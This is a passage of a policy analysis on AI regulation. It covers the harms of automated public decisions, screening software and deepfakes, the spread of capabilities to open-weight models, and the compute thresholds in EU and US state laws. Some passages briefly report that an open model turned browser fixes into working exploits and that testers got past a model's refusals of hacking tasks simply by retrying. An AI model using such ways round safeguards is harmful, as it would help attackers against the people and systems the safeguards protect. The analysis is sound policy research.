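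A royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the attorney-general repeated to parliament (Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*). RNZ (2025) reports that the commission also found that the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

Robodebt did not require AI. Officials chose its formula, and the recitals of the EU AI Act exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A law limited to AI would probably have missed it, while a law on automated decisions by public bodies would have covered it.

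From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. For several years, one of the inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials who found even a small mistake could demand the whole year's benefit back, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and promised each of them at least €30,000, or more than €900 million in total. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

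The AI Act would cover a model like this one because it treats systems that help decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. But the model only chose which files an official opened, and many families came under suspicion through fraud investigations that did not use it. The ruinous repayment demands came from a harsh reading of the benefits law, which the courts upheld until 2019. If the model had ignored nationality, the demands would have been spread more evenly but would have been just as large.

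### Screening people for jobs, homes and health care

In 2020, recruitment software at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, followed a simple rule that someone had written into it: reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law counted more than 200 rejected applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

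Tenant screening is harder to check. SafeRent, an American company, sold landlords a score that relied heavily on applicants' credit histories but ignored housing vouchers, which the government uses to pay much of a tenant's rent. More than 400 Black and Hispanic tenants in Massachusetts said this put them at an unfair disadvantage. In 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years.

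These sums are small, but one product can affect many people. In a lawsuit over its hiring software, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system. The parties dispute whether the software discriminates. At an error rate of one in 10,000 rejections, it would have wrongly rejected 110,000 applications.

The clearest evidence of harm at scale comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used patients' predicted costs as a substitute for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Programs of this kind scored about 200 million Americans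 a year.

A patient could not have noticed the fault from her own treatment. The researchers found it because a hospital let them compare thousands of scores with medical records.

Recruiters, landlords and doctors are biased too, so these cases do not show that software discriminates more than the people it replaces. But a biased product can turn the same person away from every firm that buys it, whereas a biased recruiter affects only one firm's applicants.

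### Sexual images made with small models

Sexual deepfakes depend on what a model can do, but models with that ability now take little compute to train and are widespread. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an image model released for public download in August 2022, took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 0.5% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Users have since adapted such models to imitate particular people. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), found almost 35,000 of these adapted models on public websites, with nearly 15 million downloads.

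In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites this figure and an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. The survey figure is more useful for estimating harm because it counts victims, although it will miss those who do not know that such images exist.

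The victims are often private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, found that about 56% of the targets there were not celebrities. That share may not hold elsewhere, but schools in several countries have reported pupils making such pictures of their classmates.

Large companies also contribute to the problem. The 4chan study cites an estimate that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. A law aimed only at catastrophes would not deal with these images even if it covered xAI.

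### The EU ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It has no compute threshold, so it applies to an app built on a small model as well as to Grok.

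The legal text prohibits selling or launching a system if its purpose is to make such images. It also prohibits selling or launching a system that people can foreseeably get to make them without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The recitals mention filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and checking its outputs (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

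This rule for non-frontier AI probably passes a cost-benefit test. An app designed to make fake nude images of strangers has almost no legitimate value, so little is lost by banning it. The burden is larger for general image generators, because their developers have to build filters that will sometimes block harmless requests. The law limits that burden by exempting medical simulations, cartoonish drawings and images to which the person shown has consented.

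The ban's effect on harm is less certain. The AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* explains. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate may therefore commit a crime under national law without breaching the Act. The ban also cannot remove models that people have already downloaded. But it should make the easiest tools harder to find, which would prevent some harm if most offenders would not bother to set up a model themselves.

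### Did existing law deal with these harms?

The conduct was already unlawful in most of these cases. The table shows how long the law took to have an effect and what an earlier check could have added.

| Case | Relevant law | How late it worked | What an earlier check could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Social security law, claims against the state | Scheme stopped after 4 years; court approved the last settlement after 11 | Published legal advice and a trial on old cases |
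| Dutch childcare benefits | Data protection and equal treatment | Regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million after 8 years | A test for bias, though not a fairer repayment rule |
| iTutorGroup | Age discrimination | About 3 years | Little, since the rule was plainly illegal |
| SafeRent | Housing discrimination | About 3 years | A comparison of scores with actual rent payments |
| Hospital software | Unclear | Researchers found the fault after years of use | A comparison of scores with patients' health |
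| Sexual deepfakes | Harassment, privacy and, in some places, specific crimes | New US federal law after almost 3 years, EU ban after more than 4 | Safeguards before release |

Existing law worked best against iTutorGroup, where an applicant could expose the rule with a single experiment, and worst when the government was the wrongdoer. Australian officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government continued averaging.

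Lawyers filed a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence that officials had known the scheme was illegal or been reckless about its illegality, which led to a second settlement. The Federal Court of Australia approved that settlement in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). A rule requiring officials to consult a lawyer would have added nothing, because they had already done so, but a duty to publish the advice might have stopped the scheme.

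Fraud law has a different weakness. Using a fake video of a politician to trick people out of their savings is already illegal, but the offender is often abroad and the money is gone by the time the victim complains. One elderly victim in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a scheme that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The Elcano Royal Institute doubts that prosecution deters much when AI makes abuse so easy. For these crimes, checks by banks and advertising platforms may prevent more harm than duties on the developer of an image model, who is further removed from the payment.

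Product safety law works better for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes, so regulators can see a pattern and seek a recall before anyone wins a lawsuit. No comparable records exist for hiring software or benefit decisions.

Existing law therefore already prohibits most of these harmful acts, but stopping them takes longer than people who consider it sufficient assume. New rules add most where victims cannot see the decision or where the state made it, and little where a victim can discover the wrong and sue an ordinary company.

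### How much was Robodebt's harm worth?

The second settlement was worth A$475 million, on top of A$112 million from the first and A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. An estimate of the harm should exclude the forgiven debts, because cancelling a false debt only returns people's money or lets them keep it. The two settlements total A$587 million, or about A$1,300 for each of the 450,000 people in the class action. They are also transfers, but they give a rough idea of the loss people suffered beyond the debts themselves.

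Suppose a government paid A$200,000 for an independent review of each automated system before using it on the public, and a review would stop a scheme like Robodebt half the time. The reviews would break even if about one system in 1,470 was as harmful as Robodebt. For a system that could do only A$100,000 of damage, the same review would cost more than any damage it could prevent. The value of a review depends on how many people the system affects and what it can take from them, and training compute is a poor guide to either.

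The estimate leaves out a lot of harm. If 400,000 people each spent ten hours disputing a debt, and their time was worth A$30 an hour, that would add A$120 million. Three suicides would add about A$46 million, at US$10 million per life and 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. Nobody has put a dollar value on the fear, or counted the people who stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to. A standard analysis also treats a A$1,000 loss as equal for a welfare recipient and a rich person, though it hurts the welfare recipient more. On the other hand, the estimate could overstate the value of a review, because officials who ignored their own lawyers might have ignored a reviewer too.

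The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI implies an expected loss of roughly US$170 billion a year in the United States alone, about 450 times Robodebt's A$587 million (about US$380 million). A frontier rule would have to remove only about 0.2% of that risk to do as much good as preventing one Robodebt a year. This strongly favours frontier rules, provided that the estimate is not far too high and that the rule works. It is not a reason to avoid reviewing benefit systems, since a government can do both.

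### What incident records can and cannot tell us

Whether such reviews would be worth their cost depends on how common harmful systems are. The best-known public sources are the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, and the OECD's monitor, which collects news stories automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218.

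Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (MIT AI Risk Initiative). An earlier version of the group's *AI Incident Tracker*, from before the nudification ban existed, put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk category and 3% in the prohibited one. A language model sorted the incidents, and AI Act risk levels were the hardest for such models to judge. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when researchers tested eight models on ten incidents, four agreed with human experts less often than chance would predict. Better instructions later brought the best model up to the human standard.

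The incident databases do not sort incidents by training compute, so they cannot show what share of the harm comes from non-frontier AI. Many reports name ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini but concern ordinary harms, such as bad advice or invented court cases. The International AI Safety Report cannot show the share either, because it covers only general-purpose AI and leaves out most credit-scoring and benefit systems. For fake content, it relies largely on the same databases.

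Automated decisions seem rare in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups by theme the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 involved scams and 25 political influence, while eight involved decisions by public authorities and other institutions, and five involved employment, pricing and profiling. In one of the eight institutional cases, a fault in the automatic moderation of Discord, a messaging service, led to wrongful bans for more than 8,000 users. In a count of incidents, that case has the same weight as a single fake picture.

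Reported incidents are also a biased sample of the harms that occur. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on, and then the report must be picked up by the database and fit its definition of an incident. If a shocking chatbot answer had a 90% chance of passing each filter, it would have a 53% chance of reaching the database, while a harm with a 50% chance at each filter would have less than a 2% chance. They give the example of a credit score that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the problem.

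Incident reports are also likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone would report. Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton's batch included many cases from Kosovo because he chose to search its local press. A group of 123 named volunteers supplied 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database.

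Errors can also inflate the numbers. The OECD monitor may count one event twice if newspapers return to it more than four days later. Incidents may also rise only because more people use AI, so Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to estimate use separately from harm. For example, if harm doubles while use triples, harm per use falls by a third.

New laws will not solve this problem soon. California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents from frontier developers only. The EU will require reports on high-risk systems as well, but does not oblige authorities to publish them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) note in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that developers of less capable general-purpose models have no duty to monitor them after release, so a fault that appears in several products may never be traced back to the model. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest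 in the rules, supported their think tank's project, but the law does lack such a duty.

A country that collects data only on frontier models will therefore keep finding little evidence of harm from other AI, however much harm that AI does. This strengthens the case for the light reporting duty in the earlier comparison, which would cost a small developer $2,000 a year.

### Specialised biological models

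Some small models, such as biological models, may carry a risk of catastrophe that incident records don't help estimate. Scientists train biological models on data such as protein or DNA sequences and use them to study diseases and design medicines. Evo 2, one of the largest, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the thresholds in most frontier laws. Biden's executive order addressed this by setting a reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for others.

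The International AI Safety Report cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. More than three-fifths of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools had high potential for misuse and was available to anyone. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

These figures measure potential, not the probability of an attack. A would-be attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill, and many computer-generated designs do not work. In one experiment, a model designed a substantially new virus, but that virus infects bacteria. Researchers also disagree about whether AI mainly helps experts or makes novices dangerous, and they can't easily test this because a realistic experiment could itself be harmful or illegal.

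A cheap rule still has a good chance of breaking even. Suppose it required a safety assessment and controlled access for 50 tools, at $1 million per tool each year. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by 1 in 320,000. If it also delayed research worth $1 billion a year, it would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 15,000. That larger reduction is harder to achieve, and $1 billion may understate the value of the delayed research, since the field produces vaccines and drugs.

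The Elcano Royal Institute finds that the AI Act addresses bioweapons only through general duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Specialised models below the threshold largely escape these duties. Extending them to every small model would be a poor remedy, because a scheduling program would then face the same duties as a virus model. The targeted rules that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for specialised models would fit better, because they could apply at any level of compute.

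Frontier rules would still help a little. General-purpose agents can now run specialised biological tools for users who ask in ordinary language, which makes the tools easier to use without training. A frontier developer can stop its agent from helping with suspicious requests, but a trained biologist can use the same open tools without an agent.

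## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach smaller models?

Models that trail the frontier can still be dangerous, because they can often do what the leading models did a year or less earlier. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (weights) and run it. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The model's hacking ability was six to seven months behind that of the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

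A model stops counting as frontier when enough rivals overtake it, but it keeps its abilities and can do as much damage as before unless people have improved their defences. For example, a hacking model that could break into a hospital when it ranked first can still do so when it ranks tenth if the hospital has not updated its software. A rule that applies only to frontier models therefore fails to cover every model with a dangerous ability once ordinary models have it too.

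### Why the same ability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given capability falls because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also reports that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Algorithms have improved faster. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Together, these trends would cut the computing cost of matching a $100 million model to about $12 million after one year and $1.4 million after two.

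Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took little more than a quarter of the training compute used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, may explain some of this progress. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller versions. Distillation doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so protecting those weights from theft does not prevent it. The resulting model may also need too little compute to reach a legal threshold.

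The American security think tank CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation without permission. Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One estimate puts the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek had used only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model.

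CNAS infers from the effort involved that distillation works, which seems reasonable, but nobody knows how many months it saves. To find out, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that pattern, but so could a decision to work on the most useful skills first.

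Compression makes models cheaper to run. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to about half a byte loses some quality but shrinks the model to roughly 22 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

Users can also get more from a model by letting it work longer. The Decoder reports a test by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that would take a person about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and about 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that rules based on training compute could miss abilities that come from computation during use, and that more companies could then compete at the frontier.

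Releasing weights is the most abrupt of these mechanisms because it gives everyone the results of an expensive training run at once. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that far more people can afford to run such a model than to train one. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests drops by a factor of five to ten each year.

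A developer cannot take back a model it has released, monitor the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people afford to build a model with a given ability. The performance effect lets everyone build a better model with the same money. In their example, a large developer is the first to build a model with a new ability. Later a company with a moderate budget can do the same, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large developer has built models with abilities that nobody else's models have.

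The worst new harms can therefore still require the most capable models, even after less capable models become able to cause older ones. Large developers have also kept spending more, which tends to widen their lead. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

Defenders can use that lead. A leading model may find a software flaw before a weaker one does, and the software's maker can then send a fix to every customer. The lead helps less once better models stop being more useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s. It also helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

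### How far behind are open and small models?

Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The lag for models that run on one consumer machine is less certain.

| Models | Ability | Period or date of estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
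| Open-weight | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| On one gaming graphics card | General | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

For the first row, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. This method favors open models, because they only have to beat the older closed model in 5% of simulated samples of the test results. If they have to score higher outright, the lag is six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year.

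For the July figure, the AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, which had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether either could break into a well-protected company.

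Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a consumer graphics card costing less than $2,500 lagged the frontier by about six to seven months on three measures and twelve months on the fourth, in which people vote for the answers they prefer. Newer evidence suggests rapid progress since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) finds that the best model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on another index between May 2024 and May 2026, with no increase in memory. The investor Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a later laptop model, scores 52, one point above GLM-5.2, a model 28 times as large.

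These comparisons probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. It also cannot count unreleased closed models. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models, adds in Interconnects that an average score can hide one very weak result. But he expects open models to stay close in coding, a skill that matters a lot for hacking.

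Other errors understate what open models can do. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them, as a determined attacker would. Attackers can also afford many more attempts with a cheaper model. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones after a sudden jump in capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. If open models stay six months behind the trend, they will take about 13 months to match Mythos Preview.

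### Why controls weaken over time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a government trying to keep a dangerous capability from people it does not trust. Each actor wants the capability if it is worth more to them than it costs to get, so demand grows as the cost falls. The government will tolerate only some of these actors having it, so the gap between demand and tolerated access widens and enforcement takes more work. Eventually enforcement may take more work than the government can sustain, even if its policy has not changed.

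Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach today and the cost halves every six months. Five organisations would pay that much, and each halving doubles the number willing to pay. The government will let 20 trusted organisations have the capability and spends $1 million a year stopping each of the others. These numbers are invented, but the fourfold yearly fall in cost is slower than the sixfold yearly fall in training compute implies.

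| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors the government must stop | Yearly enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $25 million | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | $6.3 million | 80 | 60 | $60 million |
| 3 | $1.6 million | 320 | 300 | $300 million |
| 4 | $390,000 | 1,280 | 1,260 | $1.26 billion |
| 5 | $98,000 | 5,120 | 5,100 | $5.1 billion |

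If the government can spend at most $500 million a year, its controls fail after about three years and four months. An export control on chips that doubled the cost for everyone would delay that failure by only six months. It would deter an actor who values the capability at slightly more than its current price, but not a hostile state willing to pay a billion dollars.

Sytsma recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. In the example, the government might monitor ten cloud companies for $30 million each, or $300 million in total, however many customers they had. That would work until people could use the capability on their own machines.

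If a developer released the weights of a model with the capability after one year, the cost of obtaining it would drop from $25 million to the price of the hardware needed to run it. The government would then face roughly the situation in the last row of the table four years early. Because open models are only months behind the frontier, the next open release matters more than the gradual decline in training costs.

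Sytsma therefore argues that governments should use the time they gain to secure the other things an attacker needs. The materials for a pathogen, for example, may remain scarce after the models are widely available.

### A six-month window for defenders

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, sees the lag as time to prepare. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (June 2026), it describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and first shared it with organisations such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. If other developers did the same, defenders could fix their software before an open model gained the same abilities. CEPS also considers a worse outcome, in which an open model as capable as Mythos appears within 18 months and regulators are not ready.

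On this view, rules for frontier models are useful even though they cannot contain a capability for long, because governments can test the leading models to learn what ordinary models will soon be able to do. But the warning has to reach the people who need it. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access to Mythos, and smaller organisations had less chance of getting it. CEPS wants the EU to test hacking abilities itself and to put duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

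Duties on platforms would probably discourage casual users more than serious criminals. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, and copies of a popular model can spread through many other sites.

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. They benefit only if they finish their protections before serious attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If both times are random with constant rates, the chance of this is

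d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

Here d is the average number of times a year that defenders could finish the work, a is the corresponding rate for attackers finding a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. Commey's baseline for a is 0.95, or about one substitute every 13 months. With a six-month window, defenders have a 74% chance of finishing in time if they need three months on average, 52% if they need six months, and 32% if they need a year.

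Suppose criminals with the new ability would do $2 billion of damage, and defenders who finished in time would prevent half of it. The window would then be worth about $520 million to defenders who need six months and $320 million to those who need a year. Both figures exceed the $100 million a year that the frontier rule cost in the earlier comparison. But only warnings that companies would not have given anyway would count as a benefit of a law, and Anthropic shared Mythos without a law requiring it.

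### Should duties follow the capability?

The opposite conclusion is that a law should cover any developer whose model has a dangerous ability, however small the developer. Otherwise the law would stop covering each ability after about six months. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that risky capabilities will gradually spread to many more people, through routes that are harder for regulators to see and police.

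This would be expensive if every small developer had to prove that its model was safe. The heavy duty in the earlier comparison cost 10,000 small developers $2 billion a year. A cheap automated test would reduce the cost. At $10,000 per model, the limit O'Keefe and Frazier proposed, testing one model from each developer would cost $100 million a year, and only developers whose models failed would have to do more. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, up to 100 developers a year would face unnecessary further checks.

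Strict duties on a small company prevent little extra harm once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous capability, because criminals can use that model instead. The duties could prevent much more harm if they applied before the first open release. But the developers most likely to make that release are companies like Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are fairly large and mostly outside the reach of American and European regulators. A rule for the second tier of developers would therefore cost far less than a rule for everyone, but it would need China's cooperation to work well.

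Keeping a model closed can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In Commey's baseline, serious attackers find a substitute after about 13 months on average, while ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, need 17. But release would also help casual criminals who have no other way to get the ability, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. In his simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, was the best choice under some assumptions.

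The case for relying on early warning is therefore strongest for hacking, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because six months is a short time to develop a vaccine. If a good defence is unlikely, preventing the first open release and checking DNA orders are both worth much more. For hacking, defenders can also gain time without regulating models. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users because the fixes were public before the update reached them. Shortening that gap would protect users from closed models as well as open ones.

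## Where do laws draw the line around frontier models?

The frontier laws of the European Union and three American states all use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times as high, and put their strictest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

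A threshold can wrongly cover harmless models, so that their developers pay for precautions that prevent no harm, or it can miss dangerous ones. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other.

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act puts some duties on the developers of all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission had suggested 10^22 in an earlier working paper. The threshold is only an indication, so a model above it can be excluded if it has just one narrow skill, and a versatile model below it can still count.

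Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The developer must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to models above the threshold.

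The Act lets the Commission step in when the threshold misclassifies a model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold that is as capable as the leading ones. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a start-up that fine-tunes a large model for a few thousand euros does not take them on.

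### The American threshold

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

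SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from another source. This exclusion resembles the baseline in a cost-benefit analysis because it leaves only the danger that the model adds.

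California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

New York passed a frontier law in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Governor Hochul signed the new version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at accredited universities and makes large developers pay for administering the law.

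Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' similar laws as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their best models in all three.

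| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^25, or 10^23 for basic duties | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the Senate's version |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
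| Developer can argue its model is not advanced | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans from 2028 |

Congress has not chosen a threshold. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would use California's definition. Anthropic's draft federal bill would use a threshold of 10^25.

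### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process a token. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold.

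DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula uses the smaller number, so with 14.8 trillion training tokens the result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published, although it took less than a tenth of the compute to train. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3 with fairly little extra training. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising California's governor, listed R1 among noteworthy frontier models. SB 53 cites the report in its findings but would not cover a model trained with so little compute.

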